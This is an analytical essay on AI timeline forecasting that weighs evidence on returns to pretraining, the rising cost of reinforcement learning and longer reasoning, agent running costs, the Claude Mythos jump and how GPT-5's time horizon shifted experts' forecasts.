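The disappointing runs have three possible explanations, which affect a timeline model differently. Pretraining's return on compute may have fallen. The return may have held while reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, improved ability more per dollar. Or companies may have lacked the chips and data for a full next step in scale.

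The table applies each explanation to the earlier worked example, in which reaching the one-month horizon takes four years. It uses METR's rough guess that compute accounts for 37% of the growth in effective compute, and it treats all of that compute as pretraining.

| Explanation | Input that changes | Years to the one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining's return on compute halves for good | Return on compute | 4.9 |
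| RL offers more per dollar for a time | How companies divide their spending | 4.0 |
| Training runs stop growing for one year | Input growth | 4.4 |

Nobody measured a halving, so the 4.9 years only illustrates the scale of the effect. The delay would be much larger if ability responded half as strongly to effective compute of every kind, because software improvements would also lose half their value. Reaching the one-month horizon would then take eight years.

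The evidence for weaker returns from pretraining was largely impressions. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that pretraining seemed to be delivering less than it had historically, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model. Grok 4 also suggested weaker returns. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Some observers blamed xAI's algorithms rather than weaker returns from pretraining.

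*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests more carefully whether larger pretraining runs still bring the expected gains. It starts from eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods changed little in that time, so most of the difference in the models' scores should come from compute. The analysis fits a curve to those scores and extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 lands on the curve or above it. OpenAI's Mark Chen likewise said that the model "does hit the benchmarks that we expect", according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, though he was not a neutral judge of his own company's model.

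At the time, one reader pointed out a weakness in the Llama comparison. Companies had become better at post-training, and perhaps at tailoring it to popular benchmarks, so GPT-4.5's scores may overstate the gains from its pretraining. Only comparing the raw pretrained models could settle this, and OpenAI has kept its own private.

The levelling-off that Whitfill and colleagues saw among the largest models could also be a sign of weakening returns, but much of it disappeared when they corrected for the ratio of training text to parameters. That ratio fell as the models grew because Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. After the correction, a single constant return accounted for 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

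A company that ran out of good text could keep enlarging its models, but each tenfold increase in compute would add less. A data shortage can therefore look like a falling return on compute, and it would affect forecasts in the same way for as long as it lasted. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* noted that models already used nearly all the text on the public internet. After OpenAI's researchers discussed the GPT-4.5 run in public, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* concluded that the next problem to solve was learning more from each piece of text.

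There is stronger evidence that RL offered more improvement per dollar. Until late 2024, according to Epoch AI, companies spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Researchers then found ways to scale up the later training so that tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, tripling the pretraining would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling the later training would cost an extra $4 million for about the same gain. Even if each tripling of pretraining still helped as much as it always had, a sensible company would have spent its next dollar on RL.

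When GPT-4.5 came out, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He expected pretraining to recover once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimated for the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly what the old pattern required of GPT-5, would have taken at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, while it also needed them for customers and experiments. Increasing compute a hundredfold every two years requires tenfold growth in capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic.

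Chip scarcity and the lower price of other improvements together explain GPT-5's smaller pretraining run fairly well. OpenAI had a limited stock of chips and trailed Anthropic at coding, so it had reason to buy the cheapest improvement first. Neither explanation requires the returns to pretraining to have fallen. They explain Behemoth less well, since Meta did make the larger run and was unhappy with the result.

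Some people thought forecasters should have reacted more strongly. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that anyone who expected AGI soon because pretraining kept working should expect it later once pretraining stops working. That argument is fair, but the evidence that pretraining had stopped working was thin. One reply to the essay pointed out that some of the models that made GPT-4.5 look weak had plausibly used about a third of its compute, and that by 2028 to 2030 companies might have systems offering 120 to 250 times GPT-4.5's compute. On a logarithmic scale, the threefold step from those models to GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of a further 120-fold step. Another reply noted that pretraining only has to scale until it produces models good enough for RL to turn them into automated researchers.

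Epoch AI expected larger runs to return soon, because RL compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the training budget. By one estimate, companies were increasing it tenfold every four months, a rate that could last little more than a year before RL used as much compute as pretraining. After that, a company would have to enlarge its whole training budget, which new data centres were about to make possible. Companies also had a reason to train bigger models for serving customers, since a bigger model may need less written reasoning to reach the same answer and so, with enough users, can become cheaper to run.

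### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited the model's gains to improvements in both pretraining and later training, and wrote that the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. Kellogg (2025), who reproduced Vinyals's post, thought the model was much larger than its predecessor. On one benchmark, accuracy rises with size among openly available models, and Gemini 3 Pro scored very high. However, Google has not published the model's size, and the improvements in pretraining could mean better data and methods as much as more compute.

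The clearest case came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and its models' scores had risen in a nearly straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos gained about eight points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. The new trend line is 1.9 to 4.3 times steeper than the old one, depending on where it starts.

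Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its human researchers, not to help from AI, and withheld the details. A few days earlier, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt had guessed that much of the improvement came from larger or better pretraining and that the run had used around 10²⁷ operations. If he was right, a run of that size came about a year earlier than You had expected. Wiblin later repeated industry talk that Mythos had perhaps five times as many parameters as the Opus models. A commenter on Greenblatt's piece guessed 10 trillion parameters for Mythos and 3 trillion for Opus, based on the memory capacity of the hardware Anthropic probably used.

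These guesses allow a rough check on the return to extra compute. If Mythos used five times the compute of its predecessor, the historical relationship between compute and time horizon predicts a horizon about 2.2 times longer. That is a little over one doubling, or four to five months of progress at the recent pace of a doubling every four months. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, so the gain was at least as large as undiminished returns would predict. However, the model's size is a rumour, and if Mythos was also trained on more text, it would have used more than five times the compute.

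The same analysis finds a much smaller jump when it compares Mythos with every company's models. By that measure, Mythos was only one or two months ahead of the general trend, and it roughly tied with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.5 on security tests. This comparison helps show whether AI progress as a whole sped up, but Anthropic's own models are a better comparison for judging the return on pretraining because they share more of their methods. Epoch AI had also expected a run of about 10²⁷ operations by then, based on the long-term growth of training compute, and a model with typical compute should score near the trend if returns are holding.

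In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, Millidge (2026) accepts that Anthropic scaled up pretraining significantly but doubts that this explains Mythos's most striking abilities. He credits targeted RL for the surge in hacking and programming, where a computer can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. Mythos's scores partly support his view. Greenblatt had expected better pretraining to help most where RL helps least, but according to *How good is Mythos?*, the model did best on a programming benchmark, where it was about three months ahead of trend. It did not set a record on a test of factual knowledge, the kind of test on which GPT-4.5 had done especially well. Some of the programming gain may also come from memorised answers.

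Anthropic's next releases suggest that the jump happened once. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored on the old trend line. More tellingly, Wiblin reported in July that progress had returned to its earlier rate over the two months Anthropic spent improving Mythos itself. He expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever a company has enough chips to train a new largest model from scratch, with ordinary progress in between. He warned that two measurements two months apart can't establish the pattern.

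If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate from a short period can overestimate the pace of progress if the period includes Mythos, or underestimate it if they use the months when companies were improving smaller models. They need to estimate the long-run return on compute, and nothing since GPT-4.5 gives much reason to lower that estimate. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of the later gains came from model size and how much from better methods, which a timeline model would count as software efficiency.

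### Slower growth in compute after about 2028

Even if each tenfold increase in inputs remains as valuable, the increases may take longer to arrive. This forecast is about input growth, so it doesn't depend on whether GPT-4.5 impressed people.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a system and using it. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs a new chip factory, which takes four or five years. Investors want to see what one system earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait delays each later system.

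OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their chips. The estimated delay is rough, and companies can sometimes build faster than usual, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

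Chip manufacturing sets another limit. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the world's AI compute was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year. Compute can grow faster than the number of machines for a while because AI companies can take chips that would have gone into other products. Once they have taken most of those chips, growth depends on new machines and better chips. If each year's chips did 40% more work than the previous year's, compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, or a little under half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

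The shortage had already pushed up the cost of renting an H100, a 2022 chip, by half since December 2025. Money may also run short. Wiblin estimated that the industry would invest about $600 billion in 2026, and that the new data centres would have to bring in about that much revenue each year to repay it.

The delays of four and seven years that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for the one-month horizon are probably near the top of the plausible range, because their main model doesn't let AI that does research make up for missing chips. When they add labour to the equation, a compute slowdown reduces growth by less, provided that the supply of researchers, human or AI, keeps growing quickly.

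A slowdown that starts in 2028 also delays later forecasts more than earlier ones. It hardly changes the median for someone who expects automated coding by mid-2028, as Kokotajlo did in the spring of 2026, though it pushes the later half of his distribution further out. For someone whose median is in the 2030s, it can delay the median by years, because most of the remaining doublings come after the slowdown begins.

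## The rising cost of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

While larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing results, AI companies found a cheaper way to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. A company could improve the model's performance further by training it with more RL, or by letting it think for longer before each answer, which researchers call inference scaling.

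Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both worked well in 2025, and their success was part of the reason some forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later. Both methods had started out very cheap and seemed about to become expensive. If they had produced a burst of progress that companies couldn't afford to repeat, anyone extrapolating from 2024 and 2025 would expect advanced AI too soon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the most detailed case for this view.

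### How little the model learns from each attempt

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) starts with the amount of information a model receives during training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and then finds out what it was. Picking one token out of GPT-4's roughly 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A model that knows how common each token is needs only about 11 bits, and late in training it can guess so well from the context that each new token gives it about 3 bits.

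Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's size. The model had about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens gives the same figure.

In RL the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns anything, and then it learns only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries this much information on average:

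bits per attempt = −p × log2 p − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

An attempt that either succeeds or fails provides at most one bit of information on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely. This falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%, so a company training a model to be very reliable at something it can already do gets little information from each attempt.

The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a hard mathematics competition. If reinforcement learning (RL) provides one bit of information per attempt, that is roughly one bit per 10,000 tokens, about 30,000 times less per token than in pretraining. The gap is wider for long software tasks. METR let OpenAI's o3 use up to 16 million tokens on each task, and Ord guessed that a typical attempt produced about a million tokens of output. At one bit per million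 tokens, RL provides about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

These ratios are upper limits on what a model could learn from each token, and Ord cautioned that actual learning may be very different. Graders can give partial credit, which raises the limit a little. The information also differs in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of unimportant internet comments. So forecasters can't use the ratios to work out how much ability a given amount of RL compute will produce. Ord thought the shortage of information would mainly lead to narrower skills, which raises the separate question of how well RL carries over to messy work.

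### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Ord estimated the return on RL compute from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. They plot the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL in one chart and the compute used to answer in the other. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range, although OpenAI removed the numbers.

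In October 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the two slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is 16 or 17 points for each tenfold increase. The slope for RL is therefore about half as steep, and the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

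100 times more inference ≈ 10,000 times more RL

3 times more inference ≈ 10 times more RL

The 10,000 is a round number, and using 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute instead of 15 gives about 4,300. But a later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, supports Ord's figure over a wider range. On another version of the same competition, four tenfold increases took the score from about 26% to 88%, or about 15.5 points each.

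Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL it used for that model, and Ord inferred another tenfold increase from the pattern.

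Ord then asked how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT to the next, which used to take about a hundred times more pretraining compute. Earlier researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By Ord's rule for converting inference to RL, that equals a millionfold increase in RL compute. He called this an educated guess. It combines two rough conversion rates, one of which is based on a single company's scores in school mathematics.

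### When a tenfold increase stops being cheap

Scaling up RL was worthwhile despite these poor returns because companies had been using so little compute for it. The table shows how total training compute changes when a company increases RL compute tenfold, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Total cost multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
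| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord's rule implies the same improvement in every row. In the first row, a company pays 9% more for training and gets a model that uses a third as many tokens for the same result, which is an excellent deal if the company has many customers. In the third row, it pays 5.5 times as much for that improvement.

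xAI may have reached the third row in July 2025. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4 showed about as much compute going into RL as into pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, whereas the next millionfold increase would multiply the cost by a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every one of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five more data centres of the same size. He allowed that one further tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but expected no more cheap ones after that.

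Josh You had reached a similar conclusion for Epoch AI in May 2025 from the growth in RL compute. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much RL compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the absolute amounts, so he used DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1, as a stand-in. Its RL took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth as many as its pretraining, and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs of any kind then used more than 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times as many. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would reach that scale in about nine months.

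The starting level of RL compute is very uncertain. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on tests after RL that used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, although it had also learned from worked examples produced by another reasoning model. But an error in the starting level has little effect on when the increases end. If o3 had used a tenth as much RL as You's comparison suggests, the increases could have continued only four months longer.

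Once RL takes up half of the training budget, its compute can't grow much faster than total training compute, which Josh You put at about fourfold a year. RL growth would then slow from tenfold every four months, or three tenfold increases a year, to about 0.6 of a tenfold increase a year. At Ord's figure of 15 points per tenfold increase, the yearly gain on a test like AIME would drop from 45 points to nine.

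Progress would not necessarily slow that much. Better training problems and methods may have caused more of the gains than compute did, in which case models could keep improving quickly. A shortage of good problems could also stop reinforcement learning from growing before the money ran out.

In a timeline model, You's argument lowers input growth. That lower growth also accounts for much of Ord's argument, because the rising price of each tenfold increase in RL compute forces growth to slow. On Ord's charts, each tenfold increase still adds as many points as before. A forecaster who has slowed the growth of RL compute should also lower the overall return on compute only if companies have to spend their larger budgets on RL. They can instead put the money back into pretraining, as Anthropic probably did with Claude Mythos.

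### Better methods and newer measurements

The main reply to Ord's estimate, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agreed with much of his analysis but said it was hard to conclude much from a few points on charts without numbers. It also argued that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and that by early 2026 companies had probably improved their methods and training problems considerably, which would make the slope steeper.

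The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase in RL added twice as many points, the 60-point gain would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times, and RL would scale as well as inference.

Epoch AI's example of a better method came from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL experiments, mostly with a small model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics, and tested each version on 1,000 problems they had kept out of its training. They found that the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

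score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from a tenth of the gain to nine tenths takes 81 times more compute when B is 1, and about 6,600 times more when B is 0.5. Most of the adjustments tested changed the steepness but had little effect on the ceiling.

A few changes raised the ceiling. The programs that write the model's answers handle numbers slightly differently from the programs that train it, and these mismatches disturb RL. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% without extra training. According to Epoch AI, the combined method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method from DeepSeek. This result came from training at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3, so it shows how much the method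 matters but can't be used to correct the figure for OpenAI.

The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, identifies model size as the most powerful way to improve results. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model matched the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. A better pretrained model therefore makes RL more productive, and a timeline model that gives each kind of compute its own fixed return leaves out this effect.

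Researchers don't yet know how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws for RL take the pretrained model as given. The paper studies the question using chess, where researchers can pretrain a model on human games, improve it with RL and check every move exactly.

The newest measurements, from October 2026, suggest that returns are steadier than an S-shaped curve might imply. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually level off only late in training, well beyond the point that most RL runs have the compute to reach. Until then, a straight line on a logarithmic scale and the S-shaped curve both fit the scores very closely, and about equally well. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of points, as Ord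 and You both assumed.

But researchers have tested these curves only over small increases in compute. The October 2026 curves gave reliable predictions for up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable ones in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 hours of chip time in their longest run to predict its result at the end, at 100,000 hours. Both tests cover at most a doubling of compute, while Ord's comparison covers a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's slopes also come from mathematics, but coding is the skill that matters most for the Automated Coder.

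### How much came from longer thinking

RL improves a model's answers and teaches it to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. A company pays for the training once, but for the extra thinking every time someone asks a question. Ord estimated that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than the models they started from, while their best results could take 30 times as much compute per answer.

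He separated the effect of training from that of longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it probably started from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the gain to longer thinking. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer thinking added 28. Training added 9 points and longer thinking 15 on graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 respectively on practice problems for AIME. Longer thinking accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain.

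Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between RL training and longer thinking. They measured the gain by how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to score as well. This came to about ten times as much, though individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain. They attributed to RL training any improvement over Claude 3.5 that Claude 3.7 showed with extended thinking switched off. Even then, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5, and Ord counted that extra length as longer thinking, which explains at least part of the disagreement. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model between the two versions, both estimates of RL training's contribution would include some of that improvement, and the true share of longer thinking would be even larger than Ord calculated.

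Ord's split is the better guide to what users pay for each extra point, but less useful for judging what RL contributed, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without RL. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes however much it wrote, while GPT-5 passed two hours. Epoch AI made the same point in its reply to Ord, noting that earlier models could not do many of METR's tasks with any amount of thinking.

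In January 2026 Wiblin cited longer thinking as one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later. He suggested it might explain more than half of AI's gains during 2025, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced.

### What agents cost to run

Ord had raised the same worry in December 2025. METR's time horizons measure the best performance a model can achieve, largely regardless of cost, so longer horizons could partly reflect higher spending. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposed tracking the hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability divided by the hours a person would need for it.

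He worked from a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew as its budget rose. Every model had a most economical point, after which each extra dollar extended the horizon less, until it plateaued. At that point, costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. The models cost far more near their plateaus, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost about $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

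If that relationship continued, AI would become able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them. Ord called the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model.

Two analyses from Redwood Research answered him. One, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, separates two reasons for rising costs. An AI that takes on a task twice as long will use about twice as many tokens, but a person would also need twice as long and cost twice as much, so this kind of progress can continue without making AI less competitive. Costs can also grow as a share of what a person would charge for the same work, and only then do they become a limit.

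In its second analysis, Redwood measured that share using METR's data. For each model, Redwood took successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon, estimated their cost from token counts and market prices, and divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the share stayed around 3% while horizons grew. Redwood also recalculated the horizons, counting a success only if it cost less than a fixed fraction of the human cost. Even with the limit at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months, much as they did with no limit.

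Ord's figures are so much higher because he divided the budget needed for tasks much longer than a model's horizon by the horizon itself. A larger budget keeps raising the horizon partly because it lets the model succeed at a few of these long, expensive tasks. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method the model needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

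Redwood's method better estimates the cost of work at a model's horizon, but it may understate that cost because models probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed attempts raised the cost of o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. All the tasks are also tidier than most paid work.

Wiblin then withdrew part of his January argument. He still thought models were writing far longer chains of thought, but mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. He no longer expected the cost of longer thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years. He listed this among five reasons for expecting AGI sooner, but noted that the evidence was one analysis of one benchmark.

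He also concluded from the 3% figure that a company could let a model think for about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. By Ord's exchange rate, that would help as much as nearly a thousand times more RL, although the plateaus on METR's chart suggest that models often couldn't use so much thinking well. The gain would happen only once, and progress would then return to the earlier trend.

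The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's reply to Ord put the decline very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

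If that rate continued, an AI that cost ten times too much when it first appeared would become affordable in 12 to 17 months. The delay could be longer for real work, because companies often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, and the small models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

Whether this delay belongs in a forecast depends on the milestone. It doesn't affect the date when an AI can first do something with no limit on compute. The Automated Coder milestone does have a limit. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI must match the company's human programmers while using no more than 5% of the company's compute. An AI that needed half of the company's compute to do this wouldn't count until it needed only a tenth as much.

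An AI company also pays less than its customers to use its models. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026, which would put the cost of running them at less than a third of the price. When the company uses its models internally, it gives up the revenue it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers. But even at the prices customers paid, the models cost only about 3% as much as a human, so running costs gave little reason to delay the forecast for an Automated Coder.

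### Whether the fast trend was a one-time gain

Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from the growth of RL, without relying on running costs. In December 2025 he leaned towards treating the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 as temporary, because companies had begun to scale up RL that year and could not keep doing so once it made up most of their training compute. He expected progress to return towards its long-run average "starting about now", or whenever RL reached that point.

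Kokotajlo thought it plausible but less likely that the faster growth instead marked the start of a superexponential trend. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, and he had no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth in those.

The earlier worked example, in which GPT-5 is 8.6 doublings short of a one-month horizon, shows how much depends on the answer. The table assumes that the horizon doubles every four months during the fast trend, then returns to doubling every seven months.

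| How long the fast trend lasts after GPT-5 | Years from GPT-5 to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| It never slows | 2.9 |
| Two years | 3.5 |
| One year | 4.3 |
| It ends at once | 5.0 |

A temporary burst of progress still brings forward the expected date of advanced AI, because models keep the abilities they have gained. One year of four-month doublings produces as much progress as 21 months of seven-month doublings, so the forecast moves nine months earlier even if growth then returns to the seven-month rate. A forecaster who expects the old rate to return should extrapolate it from the newest models' level, not from the old trend line.

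The timing of the speed-up fits Kokotajlo's explanation only roughly. Wiblin dates the faster growth in time horizons to mid-2024, shortly before o1-preview came out, but he dates the speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index to that September, when reasoning models arrived. Better training of ordinary models may therefore have started the faster trend, and RL may then have sustained it.

Greenblatt gave a more general reason not to expect a slowdown. He argued in 2025 that steady AI progress is the sum of many separate advances, each of which eventually stops producing gains, so the trend continues only if companies keep finding new ones. On that view, the end of cheap RL would slow progress only if companies found nothing equally good to replace it.

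By July 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Wiblin reported that time horizons were still doubling about every four months and that the Epoch index was still rising two to three times as fast as before reasoning models. He attributed the useful coding agents of late 2025 to more data, compute and RL. This did not contradict Ord, who had allowed for one more jump from RL, but it was evidence against a slowdown beginning around the end of 2025.

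It is weaker evidence about the return on RL compute, because companies were also enlarging their pretraining runs and improving their methods, and at Anthropic, by METR's later estimate, AI was speeding up the research. Any of these could have made up for slower growth in RL compute. To separate them, forecasters would need to know how much RL went into each new model, which the leading companies don't publish.

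## GPT-5 and a time-horizon trend that did not jump

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and several forecasters treated it as a test of whether reinforcement learning was about to produce a sudden jump in ability. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a record but not a jump. Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that his forecasting model had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He concluded that AI was progressing exactly as fast as he had thought and left his median for AGI at 2033. Greenblatt's prediction of 2 hours 45 minutes had been about as close, yet he moved his forecast to a later date, and Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt.

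Greenblatt moved his forecast later because he had given real weight to much faster progress that year. The result was close to his central prediction, so it gave him little new information about the ordinary trend, but it made the faster path much less likely.

### The jump that might have come

In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, written shortly before the release, Greenblatt explained why he had taken the possibility of fast progress in 2025 seriously. Companies were still spending so little on RL that they could quickly scale it up a lot. OpenAI seemed to have focused on problems that a model answers in one go, so training on long programming tasks, where the model writes code, runs it and fixes it, might bring rapid gains. The disappointing large pretraining runs might also have gone wrong for accidental reasons.

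Some evidence already counted against his view. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were weaker than he would have expected if it were right, and he had come to think that OpenAI had trained o3 on more software engineering than he first assumed, without an enormous gain. He still thought a jump was possible, and said that a GPT-5 time horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would be a sign of one.

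He later wrote for Redwood Research, describing the fast scenario as an eight-hour horizon by August, which would have required the horizon to double about every seven weeks after o3. With GPT-5, it grew by a little over half a doubling in 16 weeks.

METR's interval for GPT-5's time horizon ran from about one hour to four and a half hours. That was too wide to distinguish a slightly slow trend from a slightly fast one, but it excluded eight hours.

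One reader objected that Greenblatt read too much into a single product, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Wildeford also thought OpenAI had aimed the model at ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing, and had probably built it on something smaller than GPT-4.5. This weakens GPT-5 as evidence of what the company could do at its best. But Greenblatt also relied on seven months of releases from other companies, none of which had shown a jump either.

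Another reader agreed with Greenblatt's reasoning but warned against dropping the idea entirely. The reader wrote that in 2020 one might have expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots, and that by mid-2022 some smart people saw the lack of such a product as a sign that progress in the models was stalling. ChatGPT came out a few months later. The warning was a good one, because programmers began praising Claude Opus 4.5 as a useful agent about four months after GPT-5's release.

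### Greenblatt's revised probabilities

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave the full automation of AI research and development about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. On 20 August, in the post that Redwood Research published, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

He had moved ten percentage points of probability out of the years before 2029, five to 2029–2032 and five to later years. His new figures put about seven points in each year from 2029 to 2032. If that rate continued, the five extra points needed to reach 50% would take about eight months to accumulate. His median therefore moved from the start of 2033 to late that year, or somewhat later if the yearly probability declined. The chance of automation before 2029 fell by two-fifths, while the median moved by only about a year.

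Removing the possibility of a jump from a forecast produces this pattern. Suppose that 12 of the original 25 percentage points had belonged to a scenario in which RL took off and AI research was fully automated before 2029. Without that scenario, 13 points remain before 2029 and 38 before 2033, out of a total of 88, which rescales to 15% and 43%. The later figure falls less because the remaining scenarios, most of which reach full automation after 2029, all become more likely. If Greenblatt had instead delayed every date by a year, both figures would have dropped by roughly six points.

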